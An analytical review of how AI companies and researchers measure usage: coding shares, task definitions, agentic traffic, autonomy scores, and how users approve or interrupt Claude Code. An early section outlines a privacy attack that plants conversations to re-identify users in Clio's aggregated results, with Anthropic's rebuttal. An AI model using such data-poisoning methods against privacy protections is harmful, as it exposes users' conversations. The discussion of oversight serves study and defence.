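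Urania did better. With Claude models and ε set to 25, 48% of the cautious attacker's answers were correct, down from 100%. An ε of 25 formally guarantees almost no privacy, since e^25 is about 72 billion, so the noise evidently protected people in this test far better than the formal bound guarantees. At an ε of 50, 65% of the attacker's answers were correct with Claude models, and all of them were correct with Qwen.

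When the researchers disclosed the problem, Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the risk. It listed better filters and restricted access among possible remedies. In a fuller reply in August 2026, Anthropic argued that an outsider would have to plant conversations without knowing the study's question or dates, because it publishes the dates only afterwards. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling and get past human reviewers. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the clusters it was about to publish, and they identified none.

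Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They also point out that the Imperial audit did not test planted conversations.

Anthropic has the stronger argument about how likely an attack is. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, a particular person's chat has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included. But the Imperial team worked from finished results, so its failure to identify anyone is weak evidence of what an attacker could do by adding conversations beforehand. Clio makes that kind of attack difficult but doesn't guarantee that it will fail.

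The ChatGPT study's fixed labels make this kind of leak less likely, because a classifier that can only choose from a list can't copy a diagnosis into its output. Annamalai and colleagues argue that planted conversations could still help an attacker get around the 100-user minimum, but did not test this.

### Continuous sampling and long agent sessions

Anthropic switched to continuous sampling in June 2026, which lets the Economic Index show use by the hour. But more data doesn't lower the rate of classification errors, since a classifier that wrongly adds 0.32% of conversations to a category will do so at any sample size.

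Long agent sessions are harder to classify. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for about $49, assuming an average length of 1,000 tokens. The 30-step agent task in the previous section ended with a prompt of 68,000 tokens. At the same prices, reading 100,000 transcripts of that length would cost about $1,700, compared with $32.50 for the 1,000-token conversations. A large company can easily afford this, but Clio's two-sentence summaries would have to cover 68 times as much text, and they already failed most often on long conversations with several topics.

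Counting the user's messages works no better. In Anthropic's data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. A method that labels each message would give the conversation 13 times the weight of the session for the same kind of result.

Anthropic now classifies what a session produces as well as what the user asked for. Its new classifier sorts outputs into more than 30 types, such as documents, explanations and apps, and identified an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. Another measure rates how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. For a separate study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic devised a framework specifically for interactive coding with AI.

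These newer measures require harder judgements from a model than naming a topic, so Clio's 2024 error rates can't be assumed to apply to them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested one such judgement as part of the outside research programme. Claude estimated how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, and METR compared the estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers. Anthropic reports that the two were correlated, which supports using the estimates to rank tasks by length. The correlation doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because estimates that were all double the real times would still correlate perfectly with them.

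## Which tasks AI is used for

The word "task" has three different meanings in published figures on AI use. It can mean the topic of a prompt, such as cooking or programming. It can mean an occupational task, which is one of the duties listed for each job in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Or it can mean the output a user takes away, such as an email or a working app.

Suppose a student asks Claude why a program for a computing class keeps crashing, and Claude explains the mistake. The topic is programming, and the closest O*NET task is probably modifying software to correct errors, which is a programmer's duty even though the student isn't a programmer. The output is an explanation. The conversation would therefore count as coding if classified by topic or O*NET task, but not if classified by output.

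### ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of consumer ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% in June 2025. Work messages also grew in number, but more slowly. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. United Nations University puts guidance at about 29%, including tutoring, which made up about 10% of all messages. Information-seeking grew from 14% to 24%, while writing fell from 36% to about a quarter. Programming made up 4.2% of messages.

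OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular dataset called Signals. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reviews the third version, released on 26 October 2026. That version covers a million messages from each month between July 2024 and September 2026, which OpenAI classified using the 2025 study's instructions.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
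|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related, any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that information-seeking now has about the same share of messages as writing. Guidance, information-seeking and writing add up to about 70% of messages, down from nearly 80% in the 2025 study.

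The two series should not be joined, because OpenAI also restated the earlier months. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that personal and other non-work use rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026 in the new series. The 2025 study had already put it above 70% in June 2025, so joining the two series would make personal use appear to have peaked and then declined.

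The number of requests can also grow while their share falls. The number of work requests fell only if ChatGPT's total traffic grew by less than 60% over the period, which is very unlikely for a product that, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, more than a billion people now use. A decline is more plausible for programming, maths and data analysis, where total traffic would have had to triple to keep the number of requests steady. Programmers who switched from ChatGPT to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would cause such a decline, because Signals excludes Codex. It also excludes the plans that companies buy. OpenAI acknowledges in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the dataset therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use.

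Part of the change comes from a different mix of ChatGPT users. Adults under 25 sent 39.3% of messages in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026. Rijo found the same shifts in most of the roughly 150 countries in the data, so growth in a few new markets can't explain them. But new users within a country may also differ from early users, and monthly shares can't separate the new users' habits from changes in the early users' habits.

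OpenAI also publishes a breakdown of work messages by O*NET category. Its *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) introduced 165 "intermediate work activities", which group similar tasks from different occupations. Among Americans, making decisions was the most common, at 21.6% of work requests, according to Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026). Giving advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7%.

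This looks very different from the usage described in Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, a 2025 study that reported that writing made up 40% of work requests. The dates and countries differ, but the main reason is probably that the requests were sorted into different categories. If a manager asks for help with an email turning down a supplier, the request could correctly be classified as writing by topic or as a decision by work activity.

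### Claude's app and API

Anthropic matches conversations to O*NET tasks and then groups the tasks by occupation. Most tasks in the "Computer and Mathematical" group are coding. Anthropic first compared its app with its first-party API in September 2025, using data from August. Its January 2026 report repeated the comparison with data from 13–20 November 2025, and its March 2026 report did so with data from 5–12 February 2026. Each of these two reports used a million app conversations and a million API records.

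| | Ten commonest tasks, app | Ten commonest tasks, API | Coding, app | Coding, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% | 40% or less | 44% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% | 34% | 46% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% | 35% | about 50% |

A few tasks account for much of the use. In November, Anthropic found more than 3,000 different O*NET tasks on the app, but fixing software errors alone made up 6% of conversations there and a tenth of API records. Concentration on the API depends partly on how coding tools work. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and Anthropic's classifier gives them different task labels, so the same work can count as several tasks on the API but one on the app.

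The January report gives two sets of coding shares for the same week. One chapter puts coding at 34% on the app and 46% on the API, and the next puts it at 36% and 52%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but other categories are also higher in the later chapter. Office tasks on the API are 15% instead of 13%, and teaching tasks on the app are 16% instead of 15%. All of these gaps would appear if the later chapter left out about 6% of app conversations and 12% of API records, perhaps those that matched no task. When comparing Anthropic's figures with another company's, the choice of chapter therefore changes the API coding share by six points.

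Anthropic argues that coding is moving from the app to the API. It reports that between August 2025 and February 2026, coding's share of API traffic rose by 14%, which would take it from 44% to about 50%, while its share of app usage fell by 18%. The 18% fall is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other figures. If coding was 35% of app conversations in February after that fall, it was about 43% in August, which is higher than the 40% Anthropic gave as the peak in March 2025. The two numbers probably have different denominators.

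Even an exact figure for coding's share of app conversations would not prove that any coding had moved elsewhere, because the share also falls when other uses grow. If 40 of 100 conversations are about code and 18 casual ones about sport and recipes are added, coding's share drops to 34% although nobody has stopped coding in the app. Anthropic saw sign-ups by casual users increase from about February. It is still plausible that some coding moved to Claude Code, which had grown to a large part of the API sample, but only counts of conversations or the histories of individual users could show how much of the change this caused.

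Businesses also use the API for routine office work. In November, Claude wrote personalised sales emails to other companies in 0.47% of API records and built or maintained invoice systems in 0.24%. By February, the shares for sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled.

Anthropic also classifies conversations by purpose. In November 2025, 46% of app conversations were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% personal, while 74% of API records were for work. By February, personal use of the app had risen to 42% and coursework had fallen to 12%, while work stayed at 46%. Some students were on holiday during the February sample. Weekends can't explain the change, because both samples ran from a Thursday to the following Thursday.

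In June 2026, Anthropic reported that personal use made up about 35% of conversations in Claude's chat app and Cowork on weekdays that spring, and just under 50% on weekends. If every day had the same traffic, the weekly average would be about 39%. That is between the November and February figures, so personal use has not risen steadily in Anthropic's data as it has in OpenAI's.

### What people take away from Claude

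The same June report sorts chat and Cowork conversations by type of output. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Conversational outputs such as explanations made up about a third of conversations, written products such as documents and presentations another third, and code and other technical work about a sixth.

What a conversation produces is only loosely related to whether it is for work or personal use. More than 80% of the conversations that produced recipes, guidance or creative writing were personal, and about 80% of those that produced marketing content, blog posts or database queries were for work. Plans were 44% for work and 49% personal, since the category includes both business strategies and workout schedules. Translations were split almost as evenly.

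Outputs also differ greatly in how much computing they need. Among work conversations, a typical explanation used about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation, while building an app used more than three times as many as the median. Because an app used at least 15 times as many tokens as an explanation, ranking outputs by tokens would give a very different order from Anthropic's ranking by conversations.

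### OpenRouter and Copilot

On OpenRouter, programming was the largest use in 2025 by a wide margin. Aubakirova and colleagues report that it grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year. The early figure is less certain than the later one because their task labels begin only in May. Either "early 2025" means May, and programming's share grew nearly fivefold in about six months, or the 11% comes from other data that the study does not describe.

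Open-weight models were instead used mainly for roleplay, in which the model speaks as a character in a game, a story or an imagined relationship. Roleplay accounted for about 52% of their tokens, whereas Chatterji and colleagues found that games and roleplay made up only 0.4% of ChatGPT messages. Counting tokens exaggerates the difference, since long roleplay sessions use more tokens than short chats. OpenRouter's labels may exaggerate it further, since they depend on how a prompt begins. But neither problem is likely to explain such a large gap, so people who want roleplay probably do seek out open-weight models.

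Microsoft's 2025 Copilot report found that the topics people used it for varied by device. On phones, health was the leading topic at every hour and in every month. On desktops, work and careers overtook technology as the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Programming was more common on weekdays and gaming at weekends. A company whose users are mostly on phones would therefore report a different mix of tasks from one whose users are mostly on desktops, even if the same people used both products.

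### Why coding shares differ so much

Estimates of how much AI use is coding run from under 5% to over 50%.

| Source | Period | What counts as coding | Share of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | to mid-2025 | Programming as a topic | ChatGPT messages | 4.2% |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Programming, maths and data analysis | ChatGPT messages | 4.6% |
| Anthropic | Spring 2026 | Code and technical outputs | Chat and Cowork conversations | about 17% |
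| Anthropic | November 2025 | Computer and mathematical tasks | Claude.ai conversations | 34% |
| Anthropic | November 2025 | Computer and mathematical tasks | API requests | 46% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Late 2025 | Programming as a topic | OpenRouter tokens | over 50% |

Anthropic's figures for its app differ by a factor of two, depending on whether it counts computing tasks or technical outputs. Some of the difference is real change, since the later figure includes Cowork, which people use for office work. But there are probably many conversations like the student's, which is about code and ends in an explanation, so it counts as a computing task but not as a technical output.

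**User base.** Coding's share of use is 34% in the Claude app and 4.6% in ChatGPT, a sevenfold gap. Different definitions can't explain it, because OpenAI's category is also broad. The gap is probably larger than it looks, because OpenAI counts messages, which gives long conversations more weight, and coding conversations tend to be long.

People use Claude more for work than they use ChatGPT, which explains some of the sevenfold gap. Even if all of ChatGPT's technical requests were for work, they would be only 14% of its work requests (4.6 ÷ 32.2). For Claude, Anthropic classified 64% of software development requests as work. If that rate applies to all coding, work-related coding makes up about 22% of Claude's conversations, or 47% of its work conversations. Looking only at work cuts the gap to a little over threefold, and the rest must come mainly from the kind of worker each product attracts.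 In Anthropic's 2026 survey of its users, about 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers.

Coding accounts for 34% of conversations on Anthropic's app and 46% of requests on its API. The figures come from the same week and use the same labels, but they aren't quite comparable because Anthropic counts whole conversations on the app and single requests, each with its reply, on the API. If API customers had the same mix of sessions as app users, and each coding session made 1.65 times as many requests as other sessions, coding's API share would still be 46%. Coding agents make far more than 1.65 times as many requests, so the figures are compatible with API customers starting proportionally fewer coding sessions than app users do.

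OpenRouter's figure for coding is a share of tokens, which is much larger than coding's share of requests because coding prompts are long. The share of requests equals the share of tokens multiplied by the average length of all requests and divided by the average length of coding requests. If coding prompts averaged 20,000 tokens in late 2025, against about 6,000 for all prompts, half of the tokens would be only about 15% of requests, a third of the share on Anthropic's API. So although OpenRouter's customers seem to use AI for coding more than any other group in the table, they may have sent a smaller proportion of coding requests than Anthropic's customers did.

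The difference between ChatGPT and Claude mostly reflects who uses them, while OpenRouter ranks at the top mostly because its usage is measured in tokens. No adjustment can produce a single figure for all AI use, because the size of each channel is unknown.

### From a task in the data to a job done by AI

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% in its earlier work. A task counts if it appears in at least 15 out of a million conversations, from at least five accounts, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the economy AI has taken over. Anthropic also combines the tasks seen in all its reports, so the figure cannot fall.

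A person who uses AI for a task that O*NET lists under an occupation may not work in that occupation. Teaching tasks on the Claude app are mostly students getting help with coursework, so an increase in homework help would be counted as AI doing more of teachers' work. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) also describes people who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, some of which become a regular part of their work. If a marketing manager has ChatGPT write a script, O*NET lists that as a programmer's task, but perhaps no programmer would have written that script. OpenAI suggests that jobs could broaden in this way while their titles stay the same.

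Anthropic's "effective AI coverage" deals with another weakness of the simple count, which treats every task in a job as equally important and assumes that Claude succeeds. For a job with tasks numbered i, it is

E = Σ wᵢsᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of working time that task i takes up and sᵢ is Claude's success rate at it, set to zero if the task doesn't appear in the data. Suppose a clerk has nine tasks but spends 70% of the day on one of them, typing in figures from documents. If Claude succeeds at that task 80% of the time and does none of the others, it covers 11% of the tasks but 56% of the working day.

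Real data entry clerks are close to this example, because Claude covered only two of their nine tasks, but one of those takes the most time. Radiologists also moved up under the new measure, because reading images and preparing reports take up so much of their time. Microbiologists moved down because, although Claude covered half of their tasks, it did not cover the laboratory work that takes up most of their day.

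The success rates are the weakest part of the formula because they are Claude's judgements from transcripts. In November 2025, Claude rated 67% of app conversations and 49% of API records as successful. The transcripts don't show whether a manager accepted a report or whether code worked a week later. An API record may also be one step from the middle of a longer session, so it could look like a failure only because the work wasn't finished. Anthropic checked the ratings against a human researcher's on a small set of conversations and describes its measures as right in direction but not exact.

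Claude succeeded less often on longer tasks. On the API, its success rate fell from about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for those of five hours or more, passing 50% at 3.5 hours. On the app, the trend would not reach 50% until about 19 hours, perhaps because users can correct Claude along the way. These rates overstate what Claude can do if people avoid giving it tasks they expect it to fail at. The data also predate Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models should do better on the same tasks, but the measured rate might not rise if people give them harder ones.

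Anthropic had estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade. Multiplying the time saved on each task by AI's success rate on it lowers this to 1.2 points using app data and 1.0 using API data. The estimates fall further, to 0.8 and 0.6, if tasks within a job depend on each other, so that the ones AI can't speed up limit the gains from the rest. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster still has to spend the same hours in the classroom.

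The estimate depends even more on which tasks it counts. The 1.8 points include only tasks with at least 200 conversations in the sample of one million. Anthropic chose that threshold because it reproduced the earlier estimate. With a threshold of 15, the estimate would be about 5 points. Most of the extra growth would come from tasks that people rarely bring to Claude, and the calculation assumes that everyone who does those tasks would save as much time as the few who use Claude for them.

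Usage data can also make AI's role look too small. Respondents to Anthropic's survey said AI could do a larger share of their work than Claude's observed use in their occupations implied. This is partly because the survey reached heavy users and few people perform every task O*NET lists for their job. People may also use other companies' models.

How often people use AI for a task is a poor guide to how important the task is. In *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), Anthropic studied about 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, though researchers spent an estimated 27.6% of their time on it. Scientists in an accompanying survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance for results.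 If those two activities limit the pace of research, much faster data analysis would speed up discovery only a little.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Staff produced more code and closed more sales per person, but their attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The jobs remained, but employees spent more time monitoring agents, and junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Task counts would not have shown either change. Anthropic is an unusual employer because it is an AI company, and it was hiring throughout, so its experience is a poor guide to what a shrinking firm would do.

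Researchers need to compare AI usage with data on what employers and clients buy to find out whether AI is replacing paid work. OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork did this in November 2026. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that demand for freelance services is shifting as AI use grows, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Clients most want people with AI skills for those projects, so their size doesn't show how freelancers fared in the work that clients now give to ChatGPT.

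## How much use is agentic

A conversation's topic doesn't show how much of the work the model did by itself. A programmer can ask Claude to explain one error message, or hand over a broken program and come back an hour later. Reports call the hour-long job "agentic", but they measure agentic use in four ways that often give conflicting results.

- **Tool calling** means that the model asked other software to do something.
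- **Multi-step work** means that it took many steps before stopping.
- **Automation** means that a person handed the task over instead of working on it with the model.
- **Autonomy** is how much the person left for the model to decide.

A request to translate a contract counts as automation because the person takes no further part, but it involves little autonomy, since the contract determines nearly everything about the translation. It also needs no tools and only one step. Someone who designs a game with a chatbot over 20 rounds may let it make many choices about rules and graphics without ever handing over the task.

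### Tool calls on OpenRouter

When a model stops generating text, the provider's software records a finish reason: the model completed its answer, reached the length limit, or called a tool. Aubakirova and colleagues calculated the share of the platform's tokens that came from requests ending in a tool call, and report that it rose during 2025. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 handled most of these tokens early in the year, and many more models were also handling them by mid-year.

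A request can also offer the model tools that it never uses. OpenRouter started recording those offers only in September 2025, too late for the study to report a trend.

The tool-call share works well as a proxy for long agent tasks. In the 30-step task described earlier, every request except the last ends in a tool call, and those 29 requests contain 94% of the tokens. The proxy works less well for short tasks. A chatbot that looks up a football score makes one tool call and then answers. Few people would call it an agent, but roughly half of its tokens count as tool calling. Some programmers define a tool only to get the reply in a fixed format, such as an invoice number and a date, and that counts even if no tool runs. If an agent's software instead picks commands out of the model's ordinary text, none of the agent's tokens count as tool calling.

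*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can connect to, separates tools for perception, reasoning and action. The tool-call share doesn't separate these types. The study found little existing evidence on how prominent each type is among agents in use.

One large customer can change the figure substantially. A single account reportedly raised the tool-call share by about 20 points, but the paper version of *State of AI* doesn't confirm this. It shows the share only in a chart and doesn't mention such an account in its discussion of tool calling. If the share starts at s, and a new account with a fraction x of all tokens makes nothing but tool calls, the share rises by x(1 − s). Going from 10% to 30% would therefore take an account with 22% of the platform's tokens. Such a jump wouldn't be evidence of whether other customers had started using agents.

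### Agentic traffic in 2026

OpenRouter's newer figures use a different measure, based on a monthly scoring system that labels API keys (the credentials a customer's software uses to identify itself). EconoTimes reports that keys labeled agentic generated 76% of tokens in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Because the label applies to the whole key, if a company uses one key for both a coding agent and a simple chatbot, the chatbot's tokens would count as agentic too.

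Of the 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, about 600 trillion came from agentic keys and 190 trillion from other keys. OpenRouter carried about a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, so agentic keys probably had around 2.5 trillion in October of that year and other keys about 28 trillion. Agentic traffic therefore grew more than 200-fold, while the rest grew about sevenfold. Some of this difference may be due to relabelling, since a customer who turns a chatbot into an agent moves all of that key's traffic into the agentic group.

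Agents began using more tokens than people early in this growth. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* reported the change when OpenRouter expected to handle about 28 trillion tokens a week, less than a seventh of its volume in late November 2026. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* reported that by August agents were using nearly five times as many tokens as people, and that their usage had grown about 14-fold since February.

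A five-to-one ratio would give agents 83% of the tokens, more than the 76% for October, but agents' share probably didn't fall in those two months. The ratio compares agents only with people, while the 76% is a share of all tokens, including any that OpenRouter puts in neither group. All of these figures count tokens, which agents use in large numbers because they resend their history at every step.

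### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic measures automation by how a person and Claude divide the work, whether or not Claude uses tools. A classifier assigns each conversation to one of five patterns.

| Pattern | Group | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Gives the task and takes the result |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Gives the task, then passes back errors or corrections |
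| Task iteration | Augmentation | Develops the work together with Claude |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for explanations |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks Claude to check or improve the person's own work |

The difference between a feedback loop and task iteration can be small. For example, Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. If the same user had made several suggestions about what the email should argue, the conversation might count as augmentation.

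In Anthropic's first Economic Index report, in February 2025, 43% of app conversations were automated and 57% augmented. In the data for August 2025, automation led for the first time, at 49% to 47%, with the rest fitting neither group. Directive conversations, in which people hand over a task, had grown from 27% to 39% of the total. Feedback loops, the other automated kind, in which people send back corrections, had shrunk from about 16% to 10%. By November 2025, automation had fallen to 45% and augmentation had risen to 52%.

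This makes it hard to see a steady trend towards automation in the app, even though agents were spreading quickly. One likely reason is that people who wanted to hand over long coding tasks could use Claude Code, which the app's figures did not include at the time. Each figure also came from a single week.

On the API, 77% of the August 2025 records were automated. Businesses usually reach the API through software that sends a prompt and uses the reply without further discussion, which fits the directive pattern. But the gap between 77% for the API and 49% for conversations also depends on the unit being classified, since a whole conversation is more likely than a single API request to show a person stepping in.

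In Anthropic's June 2026 report, survey respondents with a larger share of automated sessions thought AI could do more of their work and were more optimistic about their pay and job security. Women's share of automated sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's after Anthropic controlled for occupation, though women made up only 12% of the sample.

### How long Claude Code works before stopping

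Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measures multi-step work by how long it takes. The study covers late 2025 and early 2026 and draws mainly on Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls from its public API, which it can only examine one at a time.

In Claude Code, a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

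Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. It concludes that better models weren't the only cause and that Claude could already handle more autonomy than people gave it. The smooth rise is good evidence that users' habits or the product mattered, but weaker evidence that Claude had unused ability, since an improving product could produce the same curve.

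Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure isn't directly comparable to a 45-minute turn. METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, and a model might finish a five-hour task in 40 minutes.

Measuring sessions instead of turns gives a different result. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares sessions in which users typed nearly the same first request into two Perplexity products, Search and an agent called Computer. Perplexity, an AI search company, employs most of the research team. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. The team estimates that completing the task took 36 minutes with Computer and 269 minutes for a person who had only Search.

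The matching makes this a better comparison than one between all users of each product, because it holds the starting request constant. But people who make the same request can still want different things. Someone who types "compare these five suppliers" into a search box may want a quick overview, while someone who gives the same request to an agent may expect a finished report.

Averages over all users can also hide differences between groups. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, analyses individuals, organisations and OpenAI staff separately. Individuals have often done little to build the agent into their work, while OpenAI staff can use it without limits.

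### Approvals, interruptions and questions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and that the rate passed 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

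Anthropic attributes the increase to a change in how people supervise Claude. A new user checks each step in advance and has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets Claude run and steps in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rate may also have risen because experienced users give Claude harder and longer tasks. A ten-minute turn offers far more chances to interrupt than a ten-second one, so interruptions per minute would better measure how closely people were watching.

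The most experienced users on these curves are also unusual. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may therefore reflect how casual users differ from very heavy ones, which would exist even if nobody changed their habits.

Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Its most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%) and to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). It stopped to ask for approval in 11% of cases. People most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical context (32%), followed by complaints that it was slow, stuck or doing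 too much (17%). In 7% of interruptions, they had enough help to continue alone.

A session in which Claude asks many questions involves less autonomy than its length suggests. The questions are an imperfect check, though, because Claude may ask when it doesn't need to and fail to ask when it should.

At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded. Staff at an AI company are also better placed than most people to know when they can leave an agent alone.

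### What the API does and doesn't show about an agent

Claude Code is a single product that people use almost entirely for software, whereas the API sample covers thousands of customers. Even in the API sample, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, while customer service, sales, finance and other areas each accounted for no more than a few percent.

These figures are shares of calls. An agent that makes 290 calls to fix one bug is 290 times as likely to appear in the sample as an agent that makes one call to book a meeting. If coding agents made half of all calls, and ten times as many calls per task as other agents, they would account for only about 9% of tasks. Software engineering's share of agent tasks is therefore probably well below its share of calls.

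Claude judged how each call fitted into a larger job. It classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. It found some form of human involvement in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

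The model's developer has to infer such things because most of an agent lies outside the model. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The model can't move money, so it generates a few lines of text that name a refund tool, an order number and an amount. The shop's software might then pay the refund, send it to a manager, or reject it because it exceeds the agent's $50 limit. If the shop is only testing the agent, the software might run the refund against a made-up database.

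The developer then receives another request containing the tool's result, "refund completed". The result can be the same whether a manager approved the refund, nobody approved it, or there was no real customer. For example, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades in its sample had gone through, and it suspects that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

Anthropic also can't reliably link separate API requests into a session. The history in a request shows what the agent has done so far, but Anthropic can't reliably connect that request to those from other agents working on the same job.

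Manual checks showed that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a customer's message can look like an instruction even if the agent is only screening it for abuse. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. They are upper bounds only on involvement visible in the request, and would not count a manager who reviews the day's refunds every evening.

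The companies that build agents have the information that the model's developer lacks. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent from its orchestration code, the software that runs the model in a loop. This doesn't require running the agent, and the code would usually contain the approval steps and limits. But someone would have to persuade the companies to share their code.

### Autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5

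Calculations, translations and short answers scored lowest on the scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme") in Anthropic's June 2026 report. Apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest, because they require many choices the user hasn't specified.

Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on autonomy, on average, than conversations in chat and Cowork. About a third of the gap arose because people make different things with Claude Code. The other two thirds, about 0.25 points, arose because people delegated more of the work when making the same things. The clearest case is blog posts, which took one prompt in Claude Code and 13 rounds in chat and Cowork. For scripts and code snippets, the gap was 0.53 points.

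Better models explain only part of this. Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, ran 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among sessions that used Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher for autonomy. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. But people who like to delegate may choose Claude Code, so moving a chat user to it wouldn't necessarily raise autonomy by the same amount.

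A gap of 0.37 points is also fairly small on a scale that spans four points. The difference between one prompt and 13 rounds looks much larger, but the number of prompts doesn't measure autonomy directly. One prompt with a two-page outline of a blog post can leave Claude fewer decisions than 13 vague prompts.

The February study had scored the autonomy of individual tool calls from 1 to 10. Groups of calls that sent automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6, while restaurant bookings and small code changes scored between 3 and 4. An automatic reminder runs without a person's instruction but involves almost no judgement, so the earlier scale seems to have given more weight to acting unprompted and the later one to making choices. Scores on one scale can't be converted to the other.

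### Perplexity's browser agent

Outside coding, the most detailed evidence about agents comes from *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose built-in assistant can click through websites, send emails and buy things. The data run from Comet's launch on 9 July to 22 October 2025.

The team counted a query as agentic only if the assistant controlled the browser or acted in another application, such as a calendar. Web searches and running code didn't count, because they return information without changing anything outside the assistant. This definition is much stricter than OpenRouter's tool-call measure, which would count both.

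The study used three samples. The adoption figures cover all Comet users, who numbered in the millions and made hundreds of millions of queries. The occupation data came from a random sample of 100,000 users, and the task data came from another 100,000 people who had used the agent. The team excluded business and government customers, private browsing, and anyone who had refused to let Perplexity train models on their data.

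The researchers also excluded queries that triggered more than one call to the browser agent or to an outside application, so that each query had a clear purpose. They describe such queries as rare. The study is therefore a good source on which tasks people give to agents, but a poor one on long jobs that combine several applications.

| Topic | Share of agentic queries |
|---|---|
| Productivity and workflow | 36% |
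| Learning and research | 21% |
| Media and entertainment | 16% |
| Shopping | 10% |

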